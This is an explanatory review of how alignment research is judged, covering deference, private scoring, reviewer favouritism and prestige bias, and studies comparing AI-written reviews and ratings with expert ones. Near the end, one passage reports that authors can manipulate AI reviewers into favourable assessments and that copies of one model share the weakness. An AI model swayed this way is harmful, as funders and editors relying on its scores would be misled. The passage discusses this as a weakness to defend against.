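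People in the field argue about how much to defer to its best-known thinkers. A 2022 forum post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, says that Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone, but has also made several dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions. It concludes that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. The post shows that its writer thought some people deferred too much, but it doesn't measure how many did.

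Other writers accept that some deference is unavoidable, since nobody can work out every question alone. *The problem of graceful deference* asks how people can defer without damaging the group's ability to reason. *Dangers of deference* recommends using other people's arguments and information while still thinking for oneself. In the cascade model, this means passing on signals as well as verdicts.

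Double counting is a plausible problem because many researchers came to the field through the same writing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's work helped shape their decision to join. An outsider who sees 50 researchers endorse a claim and one reject it would normally side with the 50, but should be less confident if most of them learnt the claim from the same essays. Still, someone can join a field because of an author and later reject his conclusions, as several critics of Yudkowsky have.

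The TASTE study is mild evidence that people in the field don't all think alike, since its raters agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. But the raters saw no author, karma score or famous supporter for the proposals they scored, so they had nobody to defer to. They might agree far more about a well-known agenda. Researchers could test this by showing half the raters a true endorsement from a prominent figure and comparing their scores with the other half's.

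### Which remedies work?

Having judges score privately before any discussion has the best support. It records each judge's opinion before anyone else can influence it, and the organiser can go back to those first scores if the discussion goes badly. In Teplitskiy's study, the organisers based the awards on the first scores alone.

Boudreau describes a Finnish experiment in which two panels scored the same 65 grant proposals. Two reviewers from each panel scored every proposal before the panel discussed it. The panels' agreed scores differed by at least two points, on a six-point scale, for 26% of proposals. When the researchers instead averaged the reviewers' first scores, the panels differed by that much for 14% of proposals. Part of that drop is an artefact, because averaging makes extreme scores rarer. The kappa, weighted by the size of each disagreement, was 0.23 for both sets of scores.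 Discussion therefore didn't make the panels more consistent, or clearly less consistent.

Stelmakh and colleagues cite a similar result from reviews of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement between the two reviewers who talked, but not between reviewers in different pairs.

Organisers need not abandon discussion, which improved the combined answers of several groups in the experiment by Navajas and colleagues. If they collect private scores before and after the discussion, as in the IDEA protocol, they can see how far people moved and towards whom.

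One worry about private scoring is that reviewers will refuse to change a score they have written down. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested this in a randomised trial with 108 researchers and found no significant evidence of it. A trial of that size could miss a small effect, but the worry isn't a strong reason to skip private scoring.

The case for hiding vote counts is less direct. The news-site experiment shows that false votes can change later ones, so hiding the totals should remove that influence, but the experiment didn't test this. Hiding them would also make it harder for readers to decide what to read, since they use karma for that. The Unjournal offers a compromise in one view of its list of papers that it might evaluate, which hides a paper's existing scores until the user has rated it. This is a sensible design, but there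 seem to be no published results on whether it improves the ratings.

LessWrong could test the idea by hiding karma on a random half of new posts for their first week. It could then compare how well each half's karma predicted the results of the annual review a year later. Ideally, voters in the review would not see the earlier totals.

Forum writers also recommend that people report their own impression separately from their all-things-considered belief. A researcher's impression is what she would conclude from the evidence and arguments she has assessed herself. Her all-things-considered belief also takes account of what other people think. If her impression is that an agenda has a 20% chance of success, but a respected colleague says 90%, she might reasonably believe 55%. An organiser who will average everyone's answers should ask for the 20%, because the average already includes the colleague's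 answer, but someone who can ask only her should ask for the 55%.

This remedy takes almost no effort, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Once people have heard a famous colleague's view, they may no longer know what they would have thought without it. The two questions will probably work best if the organiser collects the impression as a private first score, before anyone shares an opinion.

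The evidence for random speaking order is weaker. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which people chosen at random to propose the first solution swayed the group much less than people who volunteered to. But the groups knew the choice was random and may have discounted the first proposal for that reason. At ICML, where reviewers had already submitted their scores, who spoke first made no detectable difference. Random order is still worth using if a meeting has to start without private scores, because it stops the most assertive person from always going first.

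None of these measures prevents the same evidence from being counted twice. To prevent that, an organiser has to ask judges what their opinions are based on. If six of eight reviewers cite the same experiment in support of an agenda, the organiser should treat their agreement as little stronger evidence than the experiment alone, and could spend the next part of the budget on repeating the experiment.

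## Do reviewers favour work from their own circle?

Reviewers tend to favour their own circle, but people close to a piece of work can also judge it better. In a study of more than 90,000 grant applications, the benefit of reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their favouritism.

In-group reviewing is review by people who share the author's network, employer, funder or school of thought. Such reviewers may favour a paper because they know the author, trust a famous name or institution, or believe in the agenda the work belongs to. A remedy for one of these biases may not reduce the others. For example, hiding the author's name can prevent favours to friends, but any specialist can still see which agenda a paper supports.

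### Friends on the committee

The best-known study of personal ties, *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), analysed scores that the Swedish Medical Research Council had refused to release until a court ruled that they were official documents. In 1995, 114 people applied for the council's 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Committees of five rated each applicant's competence from 0 to 4, and members could not score applicants they had ties to.

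Wennerås and Wold found that applicants with a tie to a committee member, about one in eight, scored 0.22 points higher for competence than applicants of the same sex with similar publication records. They measured those records in impact points, the sum of the impact factors (average citations per paper in a year) of the journals that had published the applicant's papers. The average applicant had 40 impact points, and a tie added the same amount to the competence score as 67 more impact points would (95% interval 29 to 105).

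Only about 14 of the 114 applicants had ties to a committee member, and they may have been better than the others in ways that publications don't show. But the members with ties had not scored these applicants, which suggests that conflict-of-interest rules may not be enough to prevent favouritism. Wennerås and Wold think the neutral members raised their scores for people connected to a colleague.

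There have been few later checks because, as Sandstrom (2011) explains, researchers rarely have the data. Sandstrom cites a 2008 study by Sandström and Hällsten that also found an advantage in having a "friend" on the committee. Both studies relied on ties that members had declared, so they would miss undeclared friendships. Holst and Hägg (2017), in *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position*, updated the Swedish work at the Karolinska Institute, a medical university, but their main finding is about sex and nationality.

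### Famous names

The evidence on prestige is stronger, because experiments can show the author's name to some reviewers and hide it from others. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment in which a computer science conference sent each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a famous author's paper had a 25% chance of a positive review without the name, it would have about a 35% chance with it.

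This comparison isn't perfectly fair, because reviewers bid for the papers they wanted. Those who could see names bid more for papers from top institutions, and reviewers who ask for a paper because they admire its author will probably like it. *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (Uchida, 2025) avoided this problem by assigning 657 papers to 245 reviewers at random. Hiding names still helped early-career authors and those from outside the top 20 institutions.

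In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sought reviews of a single economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his little-known former student. According to *Pandora's Box*, they invited 3,300 researchers, and 821 agreed. Researchers were more likely to agree when the invitation named Smith (38.5%) than when it named Inoua (28.5%). To stop this from distorting the scores, they took the reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly assigned them to see Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

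| Author shown | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

A reviewer who can't check every step of an argument may reasonably trust a Nobel laureate more than a beginner. But an editor who averages three such reviews counts the author's reputation three times. The experiment used only one paper, and nobody knows which group of reviewers judged it most accurately.

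Tomkins and colleagues also describe an older experiment, which is more famous but less convincing. Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had published them, under invented names from invented institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. If half of all accepted papers would fail a second review, as at NeurIPS, the chance of at least eight rejections out of nine would be 2%. If three quarters would fail, as might happen at a very selective journal, the chance would be 30%. The rejections may therefore have had little to do with prestige.

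Prestige doesn't always help, either. Tomkins and colleagues also describe an economics journal's trial with 1,498 papers. Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well whether or not reviewers saw their names, but authors at institutions in the middle did better when their names were shown. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found fewer papers by newcomers at those that showed reviewers the authors' names, though these conferences may differ in other ways.

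### Shared ideas

The effect of a shared specialism on scores is harder to predict. Reviewers may overvalue their own subject, but they may also see a close colleague as a rival or know exactly where the work is weak. In the best-known study of this "intellectual distance", published in 2016, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones.

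Reviewers of finished papers may be more open to novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?* studied 49 journals and found that reviewers' recommendations were not strongly linked to novelty. Papers come with results, so reviewers don't have to guess whether an unusual idea will work.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2013) found that closeness had the opposite effect at the NIH. She studied 93,558 applications for the agency's main research grant between 1992 and 2005, and counted a reviewer as close to any applicant they had cited in the previous five years. The NIH barred co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or scoring an application, so the study mainly concerns shared research interests rather than friendship.

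### How Li separated favour from knowledge

Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants had to present substantial early results, and they often published that work even if they weren't funded. She matched each application's title to papers on the same topic that the applicant published within a year of the review, and counted those papers' later citations. Funded and unfunded applications with the same score had similar counts, which suggests that the grants had not inflated them.

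Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Good scientists get cited by more reviewers, so simply comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would have been misleading. Permanent members served four-year terms and had more influence. They typically gave first assessments of eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members did one or two. Permanent and temporary members had similar publication records, and many people served in both roles at different times.

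Her analysis amounts to this equation:

chance of funding = baseline + favour × closeness + (sensitivity + extra sensitivity × closeness) × quality

Li found that close reviewers favour their own area, which gives every application from it the same boost, whatever its quality. They also know more about the area, which widens the gap between good and bad applications. One extra permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points. Every 100 later citations went with a rise of 0.67 points for applicants close to one temporary member, and 1.09 points for those close to one permanent member.

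The table applies these figures to an imaginary application with a baseline chance of 20%.

| Later citations | Close to a temporary member | Close to a permanent member | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.5% | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 20.7% | 21.6% | 0.9 points |
| 300 | 22.0% | 23.8% | 1.8 points |

The difference in the first row comes from favouritism, and its growth from row to row comes from better information. An analyst who looked only at the last row would have attributed all 1.8 points to favouritism.

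Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. About 2.7% of decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer publications and citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li says more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

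A gain of 2–3% is small, and the choice of committee mattered more. If an application's quality rose by one standard deviation, its chance of funding rose by 6.3% in the median committee and by at least 13.3% in the best quarter of committees. In the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to be funded.

One reason not to apply this result directly to alignment is that an alignment panel might consist entirely of insiders. The average NIH committee had 30 members, and only two of them had cited a typical applicant, so adding one insider brought in knowledge that the committee mostly lacked. Adding another insider to a panel of insiders would contribute much less.

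The other reason is that Li measured quality by citations. If everyone in a field shares a mistaken idea, they will fund and cite papers based on it, so the reviewers will appear well informed. She also warned in the American Economic Association interview *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that a field which looks like a closed club may discourage people from entering it, a loss her estimate doesn't include.

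### Connections in alignment research

The same organisations often write, fund and judge alignment research. AISI funds alignment projects, and its staff wrote project ideas for Anthropic's fellowship. Another fellowship, MATS, supplied some of the raters in the TASTE study. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round recommended about $920,000 for FAR.AI, which had earlier published interviews about which research directions look best. Sempere belonged to the same community as the Long-Term Future Fund managers whose grants he evaluated.

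These connections don't show that anyone scored a friend's work too generously. Nobody seems to have counted how often alignment reviewers share an employer, funder or fellowship with the people they review, though a funder could easily do so. If a quarter of its reviewers and a quarter of its applicants had been through the same fellowship, random assignment would have former fellows reviewing other former fellows in about 6% of reviews. If the actual figure were 20%, the funder's way of choosing experts would also be selecting people from the applicants' own network.

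### Would outsiders judge the work better?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that effective altruists don't review their research properly. Much of it appears on blogs and forums that are committed to a cause, and readers comment only after publication. Few of the commenters are leading specialists. Even when a foundation pays experts to review a report beforehand, it often reveals their identities to the author and doesn't let them stop publication. Thorstad thinks reviewers who want to stay on good terms with the foundation will therefore soften their criticism.

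His evidence that ordinary peer review works is weaker. He points out that NIH scores and economics referees' recommendations correlate with later citations, but the NIH scores do little to predict which of two good grants will do better. He also offers no measurements to support his claim that most scholars think poorly of the movement's research. He was writing mainly about forum posts and foundation reports, whereas many technical alignment papers go through conference review.

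The usual argument against outside reviewers is that they don't understand the problems, and the Alignment Journal's founders say this of traditional journals. Li's results give it some support, since committees judged applications better when influential members knew the area. Even the outsiders in her study were specialists in related medical research, whereas a typical machine learning reviewer may be much less familiar with the subject of a paper about whether an AI system could hide its goals.

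But this reply doesn't answer Thorstad's complaints about procedure, because a specialist can review a paper anonymously, before publication, and with the power to reject it. Those complaints are therefore stronger than his complaint about who the reviewers are.

### Rival schools of thought

No published study seems to have compared how researchers from rival schools of alignment score the same work, and the indirect evidence is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents were split over verifiable AI architectures, and one group of recommenders accounted for almost all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One would expect such splits between rival schools, but neither source links the scores to the raters' own research agendas.

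Cooper and colleagues' raters largely agreed on how strong one critique was, despite holding opposite views of its conclusion. That is only one case, but it suggests that people may disagree more about which work matters than about whether an argument is good.

A direct test would ask two schools to score the same papers from both fields. Suppose the average scores were:

| Raters | Interpretability papers | Monitoring papers |
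|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 7 | 6 |
| Monitoring researchers | 5 | 7 |

The interpretability researchers prefer their own field by one point and the monitoring researchers prefer theirs by two, so the average favour is 1.5 points. This figure stays the same if one group is stricter with everyone or if one set of papers is better. It doesn't show which group's scores are more accurate. To find out, the organiser would need papers with known replication results, and could then check, as Li did, whether each group was also better at telling good work from bad in its own field.

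### Reducing favour without losing knowledge

If researchers add 1.5 points to every project in their own field, they still rank those projects in the same order. A funder could therefore let specialists rank the projects within each agenda and give outsiders more say in dividing money between agendas. The funder would still need other safeguards against specialists favouring their friends within an agenda.

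Blind review has the best evidence behind it, at least as a remedy for prestige bias, but reviewers can often work out who wrote a paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Reviewers who have read the preprint already know who wrote it. The most famous authors are probably the easiest to recognise, so blinding works least well for them.

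Grant reviewers also have a good reason to ask who will do the work. They could score the idea first without names, then see the team and score its ability separately. By keeping both scores, the funder could see how much the names changed the ranking.

Conflict rules are worth having for close personal ties, but the Swedish study suggests that excluding the panel member with the tie from scoring isn't enough. Sending the application to a panel on which the applicant has no ties would be safer. In a small field, the rules can't be too broad. If 20 people can judge a topic, barring an applicant's colleagues and recent co-authors might leave 12, but barring everyone with the same funder might leave two. Reviewers could declare weaker ties, such as a shared funder, without withdrawing.

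Reviewers from adjacent disciplines can question assumptions that a whole school shares. A statistician may notice that a test for deception has too few examples without having any opinion about whether deception is the main danger. But Boudreau and colleagues found that specialists gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so adding outsiders could make a panel more generous rather than harsher.

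**Separate scores for correctness and importance** would let a funder rely on specialists to judge correctness and a broader group to judge importance. According to 27 UNIHTED's *Peer Review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, NIH reviewers assess the importance of research separately from its rigour and feasibility. Separate scores won't remove favouritism completely, because someone who loves an agenda may also check its proofs less carefully. In the Swedish study, personal ties raised scores for competence, which ought to be one of the more objective criteria.

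A funder that has recorded which group each reviewer belongs to can report scores by group with almost no extra work. For a single proposal, the gap between the groups' average scores will mostly be noise. If three insiders and three outsiders score it out of ten, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of two points, the 95% margin on the gap is about 3.2 points either way. Across 30 proposals, with different reviewers for each, the margin on the average gap falls to about 0.6. The funder could then see whether insiders were consistently more generous, and ask them what the outsiders had missed.

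## Can AI models judge research as well as experts do?

AI models can write more useful reviews than many paid experts, and the better ones agree with experts' ratings about as closely as experts agree with one another. One recent model designed experiments more efficiently than the researchers who attempted the same tasks. But a review can help an author without showing whether the work matters, and a model that matches experts' ratings will also match their mistakes. Designing experiments well doesn't show that a model can judge a research agenda.

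### Writing useful reviews

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared 134 expert reviews of 124 manuscripts with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve a draft before they submit it to a journal. In a survey, 88% of 74 authors rated their review as high or very high in quality, so the human reviews were a strong baseline.

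The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each, without knowing that an AI model had written one of the reviews.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's overall preference | The AI review won 132 of 134 pairs; the other two had no winner |
| Editors' preference | They chose the AI review 26 times out of 30 |
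| Incorrect claims about the manuscript | 5% for AI reviews, 16% for human reviews |

An AI judge may prefer AI writing. To test this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the model's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). The result was almost the same when GPT-5.5 could read the manuscript as well as the reviews (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). But two models may share an idea of what a good review contains, so the editors' choices are more persuasive. If all 30 choices were independent, the 95% interval for the editors' preference would run from about 70% to 95%.

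But EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that the editors had not read the manuscripts. They could tell which review looked more helpful, but not whether its criticisms were right. The lower error rate suggests that the AI reviews were not just better written.

Erz (2026) objects in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that an AI model drew up the categories for comparing the reviews, though the editors' overall choices probably did not depend on them. He also says that almost all the manuscripts were quantitative, which is a better reason for caution because reviewers of conceptual alignment work must often judge arguments without data.

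King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers or would help an editor decide what to publish. Turner thinks AI models can take over much of the work of helping authors, but that an accountable person should still decide what a field ought to read.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. Then 45 scientists who knew the papers' subjects spent 469 hours rating whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. On a measure that combined the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human.

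The models may have been helped by a rule that Kim and colleagues set, which limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. A reviewer limited to five will leave out the weakest. On whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to the team's *CMU Paper Reviewer* page.

The scientists' comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The models often misunderstood a subfield's methods, lost track of long papers, or overstated minor problems. Misunderstanding methods could be a particular problem in alignment, where researchers have not settled on many of them.

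The AI conference AAAI-26 tested AI reviewing on a much larger scale by giving each of 22,977 papers an extra review, labelled as AI-written, with no score or recommendation. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality. About 47% of reviewers said the AI review had caught problems that people would struggle to find, and 49% said it had missed problems that people would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. The survey collected opinions and did not check the reviews' accuracy, but the responses suggest that models and people find different problems.

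Smaller studies conflict. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Most of these results are for models that already have successors. Kim and colleagues turned their scientists' ratings into an automated benchmark and tested three newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 50.5%. That score also depends on how many of the known good criticisms a model finds, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 60.0%. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison between experts and the latest models.

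### Matching experts' ratings

In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same rating guidelines that The Unjournal's paid evaluators used. Both rated 45 papers in economics and social science from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, six of which appear below. The correlations compare how the judges ranked the papers. The last column shows how far the model's average rating was above or below the human average.

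| Criterion | Between two humans | Between GPT-5 Pro and the human average | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | +7.9 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | +6.1 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |

The comparison favors the model, because the average of two people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. Correcting for this lowers the model's overall correlation from 0.52 to 0.44, almost exactly the human figure. But the human figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.66. Matching the human level of agreement is also not much of an achievement on questions where humans barely agree, such as whether a paper advances knowledge.

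The ordinary correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of the ranking, is less favourable to GPT-5 Pro. It was 0.57 between two humans but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the human average. Papers with unusually high or low ratings influence this measure most, and GPT-5 Pro tended to rate those papers closer to the middle. That is a drawback for a funder, who mainly wants to find exceptional proposals. GPT-5 Pro's ratings were on average only 10.3 points from the human average, but a judge could also avoid large errors by giving every paper a middling score.

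The problem seems to vary between models. In the study's *Appendix A*, which covers a smaller set of 33 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ordinary correlation of 0.57 with the human average, close to the 0.58 between two humans. But its ratings averaged 7.6 points below the humans', while GPT-5 Pro's averaged 5.1 points above them on the same papers. A funder that switched from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.6 without changing its cut-off would therefore reject many more proposals, even if their quality had not changed.

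Klotzbücher and colleagues also report that GPT-5 Pro gave narrower credible intervals than the humans, whose 90% intervals often spanned 20 to 40 points. Its ratings were about as far from the human average as two humans' ratings were from each other, so the narrower intervals probably reflect overconfidence. This is hard to check because nobody learns a paper's true percentile. The evaluators' predictions of journal tier would be a fairer test of calibration.

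A model's scores can also match experts' scores even if the model doesn't understand the work. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) found a positive correlation between models' scores for 58 information science articles and scores from experts in the department. But the correlation was among the weakest when the models were given the complete PDF, the only format with all the text, figures and references. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models were guessing rather than judging. If so, a proposal that merely resembles good alignment research might score nearly as well as one that is good.

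Models have been less successful at matching experts on alignment proposals, as the TASTE results showed.

### Designing experiments that work

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, TasteVal, scores models on their results instead of their agreement with experts. It contains eight machine learning problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding model writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 experts to attempt the problems under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt served as the baseline for that problem.

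The main measure is:

compute multiplier = chip time the baseline needs to reach a score / chip time the model needs to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best human attempt achieved in 40. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can design experiments at least as well as capable specialists. It is unclear how much better it is, because there were only eight problems and its multiplier varied greatly between them. The best of about three expert attempts is also not the best any human could do, but the model might have done better if Jaffe and Sherburn had spent as much on it as on the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, so results from a year ago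 are a poor guide to what models can do now.

Judging a research agenda differs from the task in TasteVal, which gives the model a problem and a quick, reliable score, so the model can try an idea, see the result and adjust. Nobody judging an agenda gets such feedback, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that TasteVal does not measure how well a model chooses problems.

To test what happens when progress is harder to measure, they hid the scoring method for four of the problems and gave the model only a general description of the goal. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be chance, but it suggests that part of the model's success depended on having a clear score.

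The models were also worse than experts at recognising when a result was noise. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A judge of alignment papers also needs to compare improvements with the variation between runs, to avoid being impressed by a small improvement from a single run.

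An earlier benchmark, TastyBench, tried to measure how well models choose research ideas. Models had to predict which of 38 papers on training language models to reason had gathered citations fastest, using summaries of each paper's main idea that left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. But citations are a weak measure of quality, and those models are now well out of date, so their scores are poor evidence of whether today's models can recognise a promising idea.

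### Why ten copies are not ten judges

GPT-5 Pro cost about $1 per paper in The Unjournal's comparison, so a funder could buy hundreds of AI ratings for the price of one human evaluation. Extra ratings from the same model help a little. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* reports that averaging several ChatGPT scores brought them closer to human judgements. However, averaging can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

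The gain from averaging depends on how closely the judges' errors are correlated. If they are equally accurate, then:

error of the average = error of one judge × √(c + (1 − c) / k)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each judge is typically off by 10 points, and the correlation between errors is 0.6 for copies of one model and 0.1 for any other two judges.

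| Judges | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| One expert or one model | 10.0 points |
| 3 copies of one model | 8.6 points |
| 30 copies of one model | 7.8 points |
| One expert and one model | 7.4 points |
| 3 experts | 6.3 points |

No number of copies could bring the error below 7.7 points. In this example, a funder who already has one model's score would gain more from adding one expert's score than from adding the scores of 29 more copies.

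The real correlations are unknown, but Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. Some of that overlap will be correct criticism, so it doesn't measure shared errors directly. But the three AI reviewers came from different companies, so copies of one model would probably overlap even more.

Human judges can lose their independence too. Three reviewers who consult the same chatbot before scoring a proposal create the same double counting as three who have read the same blog post.

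Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers into giving favourable assessments. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of such tools. Using several copies of the same model offers little protection, since whatever misleads one will probably mislead the rest. A funder should therefore not approve a grant based on a model's score alone.

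King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official review prompt and ask authors to submit the resulting AI review with their paper. Authors could then keep revising until the AI review was favorable, even if the paper was no better. As Turner describes the proposal, the editor would also run a second AI review with a private prompt, which should make this harder.

### AI in the Alignment Journal's review process

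The Alignment Journal's organisers published their plans for AI before the journal opened. They want to use it mainly for tasks where a person can easily catch a mistake:

- **Screening submissions.** Software flags possible errors that an editor can check quickly. If it proves accurate enough, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors before an editor reads them.
- **Finding reviewers.** A language model suggests people with relevant expertise, including some from neighbouring fields whom the editors may not know. A bad suggestion costs little, because the editor can ignore it.
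- **Adding an AI report.** The journal may buy reports from specialised review services, at about $30 each, if reviewers find them useful. Reviewers would see one only after submitting their own first report, so that it doesn't influence their initial judgement.

The organisers also want to try giving reviewers private AI feedback on their drafts, as ICLR did in 2025. In that experiment, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and people who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The Alignment Journal is small enough for editors to check the feedback before reviewers see it.

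Holding back the AI report is sensible, but it may not keep reviewers' first judgements independent. The organisers consider it impractical to stop reviewers from using AI themselves, so two reviewers could consult the same model before writing their first reports. If reviewers attached the model's output, an editor could at least see when two reports shared a source.
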